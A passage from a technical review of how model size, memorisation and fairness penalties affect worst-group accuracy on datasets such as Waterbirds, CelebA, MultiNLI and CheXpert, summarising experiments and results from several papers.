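The theorem does not apply to Waterbirds, because the majority there outnumbers the minority by only about 19 to 1. The theorem proves that interpolation can do this kind of harm, and the simulation shows similar behaviour at 9 to 1. Neither establishes that the count decided the outcome in the image networks.

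### Throwing away most of the majority

If the counting argument is right, removing majority examples should help where reweighting fails. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by randomly cutting every group down to the size of the smallest, which kept 3.4% of the CelebA training images and 4.6% of Waterbirds. Larger models then had lower error on average and on the worst group.

| CelebA model | Average error | Worst-group error |
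|---|---|---|
| Large, ordinary training | 4.6% | over 50% |
| Small, reweighted | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large, balanced subset | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Accuracy improved for blond men but fell for others, and average error more than doubled compared with ordinary training. The worked example has the same trade-off. On test data with the original mix of groups, the shortcut classifier has an average error of 4.8% and the core classifier 10%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for linear regression with ordinary training, in which relying on the shortcut can lower test loss when the test data resemble the training data. A large model that uses a shortcut may therefore do well on the objective its developer set.

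Subsampling may also work for a reason unrelated to counting exceptions. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* attributes its success to the tails of the data. A maximum-margin classifier, which is the smallest-norm separator rescaled, depends on the examples nearest the boundary. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 50 is about 2.2 above. If two groups on either side of the boundary have these sizes but are otherwise identical, the larger one pushes the boundary about half a standard deviation towards the smaller. Subsampling the groups to equal size removes this shift. Both explanations predict that subsampling helps, so we can't use its success to decide between them.

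### Is the cause size or overfitting?

Sagawa and colleagues also varied the L2 penalty, which helps to separate the effect of the number of parameters from that of how closely a model fits its training data. They fixed the Waterbirds model at 10,000 features and tried penalties from 10⁻⁹ to 100. With reweighting, worst-group error was lowest under a strong penalty that kept the model from reaching zero training error. Keeping a large model from fitting every example therefore restored some of the benefit of reweighting, but raised average error. The penalty made little difference to ordinary training, where worst-group error was high at every strength, or to training on balanced subsets, where it was fairly low at most strengths.

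These results show that interpolation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a large gap on Waterbirds. Small models with ordinary training also had a large gap, and large models trained on balanced subsets can fit their training examples just as perfectly and still classify the worst group fairly well. Interpolation did harm by cancelling the effect of the extra weight on the minority.

Model size may still matter apart from the strength of the penalty. When Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CelebA, the large reweighted networks improved, but a small network still did best on the worst group. On Waterbirds, larger models did better under the same strong penalty. The CelebA comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the runs with the stronger penalty also used a learning rate 100 times smaller.

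### Correcting the last layer or the threshold

If a large network has learned the bird's shape as well as the background, one can change how it combines them without retraining the rest. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, found that large networks sometimes do learn both. In networks trained the ordinary way, they found that the groups formed reasonably distinct clusters in the representation just before the final layer. Each group's final scores were also shifted in a consistent direction, which suggested that much of the bias lay in the last step.

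They tried two corrections. One freezes the representation and retrains only the final layer, for instance on a subset with fewer majority examples. The other leaves the whole network unchanged but classifies an example as positive only if its score exceeds a threshold t_a, which depends on the attribute a and is chosen on validation data.

The worked example shows why either method can succeed. The biased classifier's score is 0.30 times the core feature plus 0.68 times the shortcut. Depending on the core feature, the score is 0.98 or 0.38 when the shortcut is 1, and −0.38 or −0.98 when the shortcut is −1. A single threshold at zero reproduces the shortcut, but a threshold of 0.68 when the shortcut is 1 and −0.68 when it is −1 recovers the core feature exactly. Retraining the final layer on balanced data would bring the shortcut's weight close to zero.

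Menon and colleagues report that both corrections were competitive with methods that change the training itself. After correction, larger models could have lower worst-group error as well as lower average error. In these cases, the larger models still contained the information needed to classify the minority group. The threshold method requires knowing each person's group at decision time, which may be impossible or unlawful where the group is a protected characteristic. Retraining the last layer avoids this, but balancing the groups directly still requires group labels for the retraining data.

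Later researchers found that retraining the last layer on held-out data improved fairness even when that data looked as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested two explanations on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. They first suspected that the network squeezes each class's training examples into nearly identical representations, dominated by the majority, and that held-out data lets the last layer find a better maximum-margin boundary. The evidence went against this, because the squeezing either did not happen or came after the usual amount of training, and the last layer approached the maximum-margin solution extremely slowly.

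Retraining on the held-out set sharply improved worst-group accuracy when the set had a better group balance than the original training data. Accuracy did not improve when the balance was the same, and it fell when the balance was worse. Many of the earlier gains came from balancing the classes, which also partly balances the groups. In CelebA, for example, blond men make up 0.9% of the training images, but giving the blond and non-blond classes equal total weight raises their share to 2.9%.

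This supports the idea that an unbalanced final layer causes much of the gap. It also counts against reading the theorem too literally, because the theorem describes a classifier that has converged to the maximum-margin solution. Hill and colleagues found that their retrained final layers were still far from that solution and that margin size did not track group accuracy well.

### Larger networks with ordinary training

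Most developers do not reweight by group, often because they do not know the groups. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) therefore varied model size under ordinary training. They used Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and it can use words such as "never" as a shortcut for predicting "contradiction". They varied the depth and width of several kinds of network, some starting from random weights and others pretrained on a larger dataset.

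Increasing model size did not raise worst-group error in any of these settings. The error stayed about the same for networks that started from random weights. For pretrained networks, it fell steadily with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but hardly changed on either CelebA task. On Waterbirds, worst-group error was about 18% lower for a pretrained ResNet152 than for a pretrained ResNet18.

These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also saw no harm from size under ordinary training. Pham and colleagues trained their networks until they fitted all or nearly all of the training data, so most of their comparisons are between large models and still larger ones. These comparisons provide little evidence about what happens when a model first becomes able to fit every training example.

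The benefit of pretraining is also hard to attribute to size alone. A larger pretrained network has usually learned better features, and a better core feature leaves fewer exceptions. If the bird's shape were wrong 2% of the time in the worked example, it would leave 21 exceptions rather than 105, and the smallest-norm fit would rely more on shape than on the shortcut, which leaves 50. Pretrained networks of every size did better than those starting from random weights, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

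Larger models did not remove the problem, even where they helped. Pham and colleagues report worst-group accuracies under ordinary training of 39.5% on Waterbirds, 58.4% on the CelebA blond-hair task and 67.5% on MultiNLI. They quote corresponding figures of 84.6%, 88.3% and 77.7% for group DRO, which trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), a later study of pretrained networks, examines model size together with class balancing because such training details can explain differences that researchers attribute to fairness methods. It also finds that groups differ in how widely their features spread along the main directions of variation, another possible source of unequal accuracy that comparing group sizes would not reveal.

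### Groups that differ without a built-in shortcut

Waterbirds is an extreme case because the background is associated with the opposite label for the minority. Two theoretical studies look at milder differences. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2025) gives both groups the same distribution of features but different true weight vectors, β₀ for the minority and β₁ for the majority. The angle θ between these vectors measures how much the groups differ.

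They derive the minority's squared error for regression on random nonlinear features with ordinary training, in the limit of large samples and models. Beyond the interpolation threshold, both the bias and the variance of the minority's error fell or stayed level as the model grew, at every angle and group proportion they examined. In plain linear regression, however, the minority's error could rise with the number of features when the signal was strong relative to the noise. They prefer the nonlinear model partly because it agrees with the experiments of Pham and colleagues, so this agreement supports the model less than an independent prediction would.

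In the classification simulations, the effect of model size depended on θ, the angle between the two groups' weight vectors. Larger models always reduced the majority's error, but they reduced the minority's only when θ was below 90 degrees. Above 90 degrees, they increased the minority's error, even with ordinary training. This result can be interpreted in terms of shortcuts. If the majority's weights on the core and shortcut features are (c, s) and the minority's are (c, −s), the angle exceeds 90 degrees exactly when s is larger than c. Larger models then harm the minority when the shortcut feature, on which the groups disagree, is stronger than the core feature they share.

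The benefit of subsampling also depended on how much the groups disagreed. In the regression analysis, with a majority of 80%, it reduced the minority's error most when the angle was wide. When the groups were similar, discarding data helped little and, for very large models, slightly increased the minority's error. The worked example is therefore a poor guide for groups that need much the same classifier, because examples from each group then help the model classify the other.

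Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) show in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* that a gap between two groups' expected squared errors can arise without a minority group or a shortcut. They study ridge regression with a random projection that sets the number of parameters, as a simplified model of a neural network. Their two groups are equally large but differ in their true weights and in the spread of their features.

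When the data had more features than examples, this gap peaked at the interpolation threshold and then fell as the model grew. With fewer features than examples, it mostly fell with size and levelled off above zero. In these cases the gap followed the double-descent pattern, in which overfitting is worst near the threshold, so a very large model could be fairer than a medium-sized one. But when the numbers of features and examples were close, the gap grew with size until it levelled off at a much higher value.

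Subramonian and colleagues also compared one shared model with separate models for each group. With more features than examples, the shared model had a larger gap between groups than the separate ones once it was overparameterised, a result they call bias amplification. Unequal label noise could have the opposite effect. In an experiment on coloured images of digits, they flipped 25% of the training labels for green digits and 5% for red ones. Separate networks for each colour had considerably different test errors, but a single network had similar errors on both colours because it could use the more accurately labelled red examples to classify the green ones.

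The clearest evidence that large models treat groups less equally comes from datasets with shortcuts, when models are trained with reweighting and too little regularisation to stop them fitting every example. Under ordinary training, the same image datasets show a large gap between groups at every model size, and the gap sometimes narrows as pretrained networks get larger. For demographic groups without a strong reversed shortcut, the evidence is mainly theoretical, since CelebA is the only dataset of people in these size experiments and its blond-hair task also has a shortcut. The theory predicts that larger models will be less fair in some conditions and fairer in others, so parameter count alone is a poor reason to expect a classifier to be unfair.

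## Do networks memorise minority examples, and does that cause their errors?

According to the shortcut theory, an interpolating network uses the shortcut for most examples and memorises the exceptions. Memorising might then cause errors on new minority examples, either because the memorised details distort other predictions or because the network can fit the training data without learning a better rule. But memorisation might also be harmless, and happen only because the network has already learned a shortcut that gets minority examples wrong.

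One can measure the memorisation of example i by training many networks with it and many without it:

mem(i) = P(right on i | i in the training set) − P(right on i | i left out)

An example's memorisation score is the probability that a network classifies it correctly when trained on it, minus the probability when it is left out of training. Averaged over a group, the first probability is the group's training accuracy, and the second is almost exactly its expected accuracy on new members. Average memorisation is therefore nearly equal to the group's generalisation gap, so finding more of it in the minority does not show that it causes errors. Testing this directly requires finding the part of the network that fits the minority's training examples, removing it, and checking whether test accuracy changes.

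### Measuring memorisation by group

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much training on each Waterbirds image affects the network's prediction for that same image. It approximates this effect because retraining the network without each image in turn would take too much computation. After ordinary training, these estimates were higher for minority groups, such as waterbirds on land, than for majority groups.

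Privacy research offers another measure, the membership inference attack, in which someone who can query a model tries to guess whether a particular record was in its training set. Suppose a model is right on 90% of a group's training examples and 60% of the group's other examples. If half the records come from the training set, an attacker who guesses "in the training set" whenever the model is right will be correct 65% of the time. The attacker's advantage, defined as twice the success rate minus one, is 30%, which equals the generalisation gap. Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that no attacker who sees only whether each prediction is right can do better. An attacker who also sees the model's confidence can exceed this limit, because training on an example may raise the model's confidence in it without changing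 the predicted label.

A membership inference attack can beat guessing only if the model behaves differently on its training examples than on other examples from the same group. A higher success rate on one group is therefore evidence that the model has memorised more about that group, if the attack itself is unbiased.

*Disparate Vulnerability* (Yaghini, Kulynych and colleagues, 2019) reported that the success of membership inference attacks varied across subgroups defined by attributes such as race and gender, even when the attack looked no better than guessing overall. The 2022 version withdrew the earlier numbers because the estimates were biased, but it confirmed the effect with better methods. On artificial data, small neural networks revealed more about a group the fewer training examples it had. On the Adult census data, a network with 32 hidden neurons gave attackers an average advantage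 of only 1.1%, but the advantage differed significantly between racial groups. The researchers detected no such difference for logistic regression.

The bias matters most for small groups. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, chose the loss threshold that best separated training examples from others in each group. In a small group, some threshold will separate them fairly well by chance. When Kulynych and colleagues applied this method to a model that had learned nothing from its data, they still measured an advantage of about 4% on a group of 50. However, Purkait, Brighton and Keuleers (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Vulnerabilities*, found that standard attacks underestimate the leakage from sensitive subgroups when the attacker must very rarely mistake other examples for training examples.

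Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, used a stronger attack on the shortcut datasets. They trained 32 networks on random halves of the data, so each image was in the training set of some networks but not others. For each image, they compared the target network's confidence with the typical confidence of networks that had trained on it and of networks that had not. On Waterbirds, they set the attack to flag about 3% of images from outside the training set. It then identified 31% of the training images of waterbirds on land, but only 3% in a majority group, which is no better than chance. On CelebA, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it identified 4.6% of the training images of blond men and 0.3% of those of non-blond men.

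These results are good evidence that networks memorise minority examples more than majority ones, but the size of the difference depends on the attack, and some groups are very small. For example, each half of Waterbirds contained just 28 waterbirds on land.

### Finding the neurons responsible

You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for the neurons that fit the minority's training images. In their convolutional networks, a "neuron" is a channel, one of the feature maps that a layer computes. They ranked the channels of a ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds by the size of each channel's weights and, separately, by the size of the gradient of a group's loss with respect to those weights. The gradient's size indicates how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the channel. They then set the top few channels to zero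 and measured accuracy again.

Removing up to three channels by gradient changed training accuracy by as much as 12.0 percentage points in the minority groups, but by no more than 2.2 points in the majority groups. Replacing the channels' weights with small random values had a similar effect, while adding small random noise to the existing weights generally had less. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing the channels with the largest weights:

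| Channels removed | Landbirds on water, training | Landbirds on water, test | Waterbirds on land, training | Waterbirds on land, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 10.7 | 0.3 |

For waterbirds on land, removing three channels changed accuracy on the training images but hardly affected accuracy on new images of the same kind, as one would expect from memorisation. This evidence is weak, though, because the 10.7-point change in training accuracy represents only six of the 56 training images. For landbirds on water, removing three channels changed test accuracy slightly more than training accuracy.

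The same result counts against the idea that these channels cause the minority's test errors. If they were distorting predictions on new images, removing them should have raised test accuracy noticeably. Memorisation could still have caused errors by stopping the network from learning the bird's shape during training. Removing channels after training can't test that, because it doesn't add features the network failed to learn.

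In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) trained a ResNet50 on CelebA and sampled images of 100 blond men and 100 people from the other groups. For each image, they repeatedly switched off the neuron that seemed to matter most to that image and least to a random batch of others, until the prediction flipped. Images of blond men needed considerably fewer removals. Removing the critical neurons for these images also reduced worst-group accuracy on the training set less than removing those for other people. This suggests that the network recognised many blond men through neurons specific to each image rather than features that blond men share.

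They then removed each blond man's critical neurons and measured worst-group accuracy on the test set, which improved in about 75% of cases. This is more direct evidence of harm than the experiment by You and colleagues, because removing the neurons helped with new images. However, Nanfack and Belilovsky do not compare this with removing the same number of random neurons. They also report only worst-group accuracy, so the removals may simply have made the network more likely to predict "blond", much as a lower decision threshold would. That would improve accuracy for blond men but reduce it for people with other hair colours.

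### Giving memorisation its own neurons

Nanfack and Belilovsky also tried to control where memorisation happens during training. Their method, FairDropout, adapts example-tied dropout, which other researchers had developed for wrongly labelled data. Instead of drawing a new random selection of neurons at every step, example-tied dropout gives each training image a fixed selection. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, with the settings they first used on CelebA, it works like this:

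1. Make 200 neurons "generalising" neurons, which stay on for every image.
2. From the other 800, the "memorising" neurons, assign each training image a random 160.
3. Whenever an image comes up in training, switch on the 200 generalising neurons and that image's own 160.
4. At test time, switch off all 800 memorising neurons.

The idea is that every image updates the generalising neurons, so they should learn patterns that many images share. Each image also has its own set of neurons, which the network can use to fit that image's peculiarities. The network doesn't use these neurons for predictions on new images.

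On CelebA, worst-group test accuracy levelled off at about 45% with the memorising neurons on and about 80% with them off. The trained weights were the same in both cases, so the memorising neurons were hurting predictions for the worst group. With these settings, each memorising neuron is on for a fifth of the training set, or about 32,500 images, which is more than enough for it to learn the gender shortcut. The harm therefore need not have come from memorising individual images.

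The method also did well against other methods when no group labels were available for training or tuning. The table shows worst-group accuracy on five datasets, including MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) and MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays). In the last column, the final layer was also retrained on validation data with balanced classes.

| Dataset | Best other method | FairDropout | FairDropout with last-layer retraining |
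|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.1% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| MetaShift | 85.1% | 85.9% | 87.7% |
| Waterbirds | 89.0% | 77.8% | 89.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.7% | 70.6% | 70.3% |

FairDropout beat ordinary training on all five datasets, by 2.0 points on the X-rays and by more on the others. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining alone did much better than FairDropout alone. FairDropout's results also depended heavily on its settings. In one comparison on CelebA, raising the share of generalising neurons from 20% to 50% cut worst-group accuracy from 71.7% to 56.1%.

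You and colleagues also turned their finding into a training method. After 40 passes of ordinary training, they make a copy of the network without its top 0.01% of neurons. They show two altered versions of each image, one to the full network and one to the copy, and train the two to represent the image alike. A second loss term trains the full network to predict the labels. They make a new copy at the start of every pass. Worst-group accuracy rose in all four settings, which included ViT-Small, a small vision transformer:

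| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Neurons chosen by gradient | Neurons chosen by weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 64.0% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| ResNet50, CelebA | 47.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| ViT-Small, Waterbirds | 52.7% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
| ViT-Small, CelebA | 47.2% | 56.7% | 52.8% |

It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from countering memorisation. For ResNet50 on Waterbirds, the gain fell from 16.9 points to 7.3 when the usual cross-entropy loss replaced squared error for the labels. The paper also reports no run with the same extra training but with no neurons removed, or with random ones removed. Such a run would show whether the choice of neurons matters.

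### Separating memorisation from the shortcut

In the cleanest test of whether memorisation causes these errors, Bayat and colleagues used artificial data to keep the shortcut fixed and change only whether the model could memorise. A core feature predicted the label for every example. A shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and was five times larger, so the model learned it faster. In one version, each example also had its own random noise, which let the model memorise individual examples.

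Without the noise, the model first learned the shortcut and got the majority right. The remaining errors on the minority then pushed it towards the core feature, and it classified new examples from both groups correctly. With the noise, it memorised the minority's training examples, kept the shortcut, and failed on new minority examples. The researchers also prove a version of this for linear models with a vanishingly small weight penalty and unlimited data.

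The logistic loss shows how memorising removes the incentive to learn. If m is an example's score in favour of its true label, the example pulls on the model with strength

1 / (1 + eᵐ)

A minority example that the shortcut gets wrong, with m = −2, has a pull of 0.88. Once the model has memorised the example and raised m to 5, the pull falls to 0.007, and the example barely affects what the model learns next.

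This is good evidence that memorisation can cause minority errors, but it depends on the core feature perfectly predicting the label. In the last section's worked example, the core feature was sometimes wrong, and even a model too small to memorise used the shortcut under ordinary training.

Bayat and colleagues also show that memorisation can be harmless. In a regression task with noisy outcomes, a model given weak features specific to each example learned the true curve and used those features only to fit the noise. Without those features, the model had to distort the curve to fit the noise, which ruined its predictions on new data.

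They also propose memorisation-aware training, which uses networks trained on part of the data to predict the labels of images they did not see. Suppose such a network, after calibration, gives a waterbird on land only a 5% chance of being a waterbird. During training, the method adds ln 0.05, or about −3.0, to the main network's score for "waterbird" on that image, and about −0.05 to its score for "landbird". The main network therefore needs much stronger evidence from the image to fit the label. The method makes no adjustment at test time.

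With group labels available for choosing the final model, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% under ordinary training to 90.5% on CelebA, and from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, the memorisation scores fell and became similar across groups. However, the method also makes training concentrate on examples that the shortcut gets wrong. This may have led the network to learn the bird's shape, leaving it with less to memorise, so the drop in memorisation could be a result of learning the shape rather than the cause.

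Zhang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the view that memorisation causes the minority's errors. They compared ordinary training with group DRO and with last-layer retraining on balanced data. On Waterbirds, both methods removed most of the minority's errors, raising worst-group accuracy from 34.3% to 78.1% with group DRO and 77.7% with retraining. But the attack identified about the same share of the training images of waterbirds on land after ordinary training (30.9%), group DRO (31.1%) and retraining (33.2%). Memorisation scores did not fall either, and group DRO raised them for the minority.

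Their accuracy figures also show how much of the worst group's test error could come from overfitting in the first place:

| Dataset and training | Training error | Generalisation gap | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 49.8% | 15.9 points | 65.7% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 6.3% | 15.6 points | 21.9% |
| CelebA, ordinary | 37.2% | 20.1 points | 57.3% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 8.2% | 5.7 points | 13.9% |
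| MultiNLI, ordinary | 8.6% | 29.7 points | 38.2% |
| MultiNLI, group DRO | 14.7% | 12.4 points | 27.0% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO lowered test error almost entirely by lowering training error. The ordinary network had not fitted the worst group by memorising its training images, since it got half of them wrong. Zhang and colleagues deliberately avoided overfitted networks, but the network You and colleagues studied was similar. It correctly classified only 48% of landbirds on water in training and 36% in testing, so most of its error on that group was already present in training.

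On MultiNLI, by contrast, group DRO raised training error but more than halved the generalisation gap, so reduced overfitting does account for the better test accuracy. The attack still succeeded about as often as before on the most vulnerable group. It uses the model's confidence as well as whether its answers are correct, so it can detect memorisation that does not affect accuracy.

In other experiments too, models memorised groups unequally without a matching pattern of errors. On Kulynych and colleagues' artificial data, networks leaked more about the smaller group even though their test accuracy was close to 100%. Chang and Shokri trained networks on artificial data with a penalty for violating equalised odds. With the penalty, memorisation of the smallest group doubled and training accuracy on it rose from 47.8% to 81.2%, but test accuracy also rose, from 41.6% to 53.8%. In their decision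 trees for law school records, deeper trees memorised more, with no consistent effect on errors. When depth increased from five levels to ten, the attack's accuracy on one small group rose from 56% to 71%, and test accuracy rose from 9.2% to 10.8%. On another small group, the attack's accuracy rose from 59% to 73%, but test accuracy fell from 33.4% to 28.6%.

Memorisation can therefore cause minority errors when it lets a model stop learning before it finds a rule that works for everyone. The image networks seem to learn the shortcut before they memorise examples, and the shortcut seems to explain most of their errors. A regulariser that only prevents memorisation would not fix those errors unless something else in training makes the network learn a better rule.

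## Why do fairness penalties fail on an overfitted network?

A developer who wants a network to learn a rule that works for every group can ask for one directly, by adding a fairness penalty to the training loss. The penalty measures a group gap on the training data, and training then minimises

L(w) + λ · gap(w)

where λ sets how much the gap counts against the average loss. Error rates change in jumps as the weights move, so gradient descent can't use them, and penalties replace them with smooth quantities. One common choice is the difference in average loss between groups. Another is the difference in average score, meaning the predicted probability of the positive label, among people whose true label is positive.

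### How the penalty disappears

Suppose the penalty is the difference in average loss between blond men and blond women in CelebA. Losses are never negative, so a group that makes up a share p of the training set has an average loss of at most L/p. Therefore

|L_men − L_women| ≤ L / p_min

where p_min is the smaller group's share. Blond men are 0.85% of the training images. Once the average loss falls below 0.0001, the penalty cannot exceed 0.012, however badly the network will do on new blond men. Its gradient vanishes too, because examples that the network fits confidently barely pull on the weights. Group reweighting fails for a related reason.

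In a large network, training goes roughly like this:

1. The random starting weights do about equally badly on both groups, so the gap is close to zero.
2. The network learns that blond hair goes with women and begins to miss blond men. The gap opens, and the penalty pushes up the scores of the blond men in the training set.
3. Those scores can rise because the network learns to recognise hair colour, or because it memorises 1,387 photographs. Either lowers the penalty.
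4. The network fits every photograph. The average loss and the gap reach zero together, and neither changes the weights any further.

A network can therefore reduce the penalty as much by memorising training examples as by learning a better rule. This fits Chang and Shokri's finding that a penalty for violating equalised odds doubled memorisation of the smallest group.

Demographic parity is different because it ignores the true labels. In the CelebA training set, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond, so a network with no training errors has a demographic-parity gap of 22.2 points. To close that gap, the network would have to misclassify at least 15,100 training images, or 9.3% of them. A demographic-parity penalty therefore still affects how a large network trains, but it encourages mistakes rather than better recognition of blond men.

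*Equal Improvability* (2022) appears to be an exception. It reports no overfitting of its penalty on a five-layer network with 200 neurons per layer, which was overparameterised for the German credit data. This may be because its fairness measure compares how many rejected people in each group could win acceptance with limited effort, and that gap can remain even when training error is zero.

### Chest X-rays and face recognition

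Researchers had tested these penalties mostly on linear models and small networks until Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, tried them on two harder tasks. In one, a DenseNet121 network looked for five conditions in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The table gives the AUC gap between men and women, averaged over the five conditions:

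| Training method | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised-odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic-parity penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

Every network looked almost perfectly fair on its training images, but networks trained with two of the three penalties had a larger gap on the test images than the network trained normally. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that fairness penalties can make a network less fair on new data. The test set is too small to establish this, with 234 images, about 105 of them from women. If 15 of those women had a given condition, an AUC of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.07, so chance could account for much of the test gaps.

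On the validation set of nearly 45,000 images, the average gap never exceeded 0.011. Ordinary training overfitted badly, with AUC falling from 0.95 on training images to 0.75 on validation images, but it overfitted almost equally for men and women, so the penalties had very little to correct. The demographic-parity result also needs a separate explanation, because that penalty can stay above zero even when training error is zero. One possibility is that equal average scores do not imply equal AUC.

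The equal-loss penalty seemed to work best. For consolidation, a condition in which part of the lung fills with fluid or other material, it cut the gap in test AUC between men and women from 0.088 to 0.016. Men's AUC fell from 0.896 to 0.835 while women's rose only from 0.808 to 0.819, so the gap narrowed mostly through levelling down. Differences in AUC between age groups also grew. Reducing disparities across one grouping while increasing them across another is known as fairness gerrymandering. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that large networks are prone to it because their decision boundaries are flexible. The age result is uncertain, though, because splitting the 234 test images by age leaves even fewer people in each group.

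The face-recognition results rest on more data. The researchers trained networks on over 185,000 CelebA photographs and tested them on 9,177 photographs of 1,000 other people. At test time, the network matched each photograph to the most similar one in a reference set. With ResNet-18, an equal-loss penalty gave these accuracies:

| Penalty strength | Training, men | Training, women | Test, men | Test, women | Test gap |
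|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 4.6 points |
| 0.5 | 79.7% | 80.2% | 93.4% | 89.1% | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 32.8% | 34.1% | 90.9% | 86.9% | 4.0 points |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 1.2 points |

Here the penalty did not vanish. At a strength of 0.5, it closed the training gap and lowered training accuracy by 14 to 18 points, but the gap on new people barely changed. At a strength of 3, the network could not identify anyone in the training set, an extreme case of levelling down. Training accuracy was measured using a final layer that the researchers removed for testing. They therefore also measured that layer's accuracy on new photographs of the training people, and found no improvement in fairness there either.

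A method built for face recognition, which requires the network to separate women's faces from one another by a wider margin than men's, failed more clearly. With ResNet-152, it cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photographs of people in the training set. On new people, however, the gap grew from 4.2 points to 8.1, as accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7%. On a second dataset with race labels, accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Asian faces and 2.6 for Indian faces.

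Computing the penalty on held-out images, whose labels the network has not fitted, does not reliably solve the problem. Cherepanova and colleagues set aside 10% of the face images for this purpose. The test gap was 4.8 points without a penalty, 4.3 with a weak one and 6.0 with a stronger one. Because the penalty shapes the weights, the held-out images become training data for fairness, and the network can overfit to them too.

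### MinDiff on CelebA

The experiments on MinDiff, a penalty in Google's TensorFlow library, show the vanishing more directly. MinDiff compares the whole distribution of scores in two groups, here blond men and blond women. It uses a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2E[k(s, t)]

where s and s′ are the scores of two random blond men, t and t′ those of two random blond women, and k is a similarity that equals 1 when two scores are the same. If the network gives every blond person in the training set a score of 1, the distance is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. TensorFlow's *MinDiff overview* leaves it to the product owner to decide how much performance to trade for the penalty's effect.

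Veldanda and colleagues trained ResNets of different widths, where width is the number of channels in the first block. Networks of width 11 or more could fit every training image. The table gives test error and the gap in false negative rates between blond men and blond women, averaged over ten runs:

| Width | Error, no MinDiff | Gap, no MinDiff | Error, MinDiff (λ = 1.5) | Gap, MinDiff (λ = 1.5) |
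|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7% | 48.8 points | 5.5% | 37.1 points |
| 9 | 5.3% | 44.8 points | 5.5% | 42.4 points |
| 19 | 5.4% | 44.0 points | 5.5% | 41.3 points |
| 64 | 5.0% | 42.5 points | 5.4% | 41.6 points |

MinDiff cut the gap by nearly 12 points at width 5 and by 1 point at width 64. In an overparameterised network, the training loss and the training gap both reached zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 steps, as the argument implies. But the benefit shrank before the interpolation threshold and was already down to 2.4 points at width 9. Even at width 5, MinDiff left a gap of 37 points (95% confidence interval about ±6 points). On Waterbirds, it narrowed the gap substantially in small models and had no visible effect in large ones.

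### Regularisers that keep the penalty active

If zero training loss switches the penalty off, anything that keeps the loss above zero should help to keep it on. Flooding does this most directly. It replaces the ordinary loss L with

|L − b| + b

where b is the flood level. Below b, this equals 2b − L, which reverses the updates, so the ordinary loss hovers around b. That leaves room for the scores of blond men and blond women to differ and for MinDiff to act on the difference.

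Veldanda and colleagues compared flooding with weight decay and early stopping. After training, they chose separate decision thresholds for men and women so as to hold the false negative gap to 10 points at the lowest possible error. The table therefore gives test error at a fixed limit on the gap, rather than the gap itself:

| Method | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No MinDiff | 5.92% | 6.51% | 5.76% |
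| MinDiff (λ = 1.5) | 6.36% | 6.54% | 6.07% |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.001 | 5.82% | 6.53% | 5.08% |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.1 | 6.15% | 5.82% | 6.57% |
| MinDiff, early stopping | 6.37% | 5.63% | 4.70% |
| MinDiff, flooding at 0.05 | 6.28% | 6.30% | 5.49% |
| MinDiff, flooding at 0.1 | 6.30% | 5.25% | 4.67% |

These figures come from the 2022 version of the paper, and Veldanda and colleagues drew the same conclusions in the 2023 journal version.

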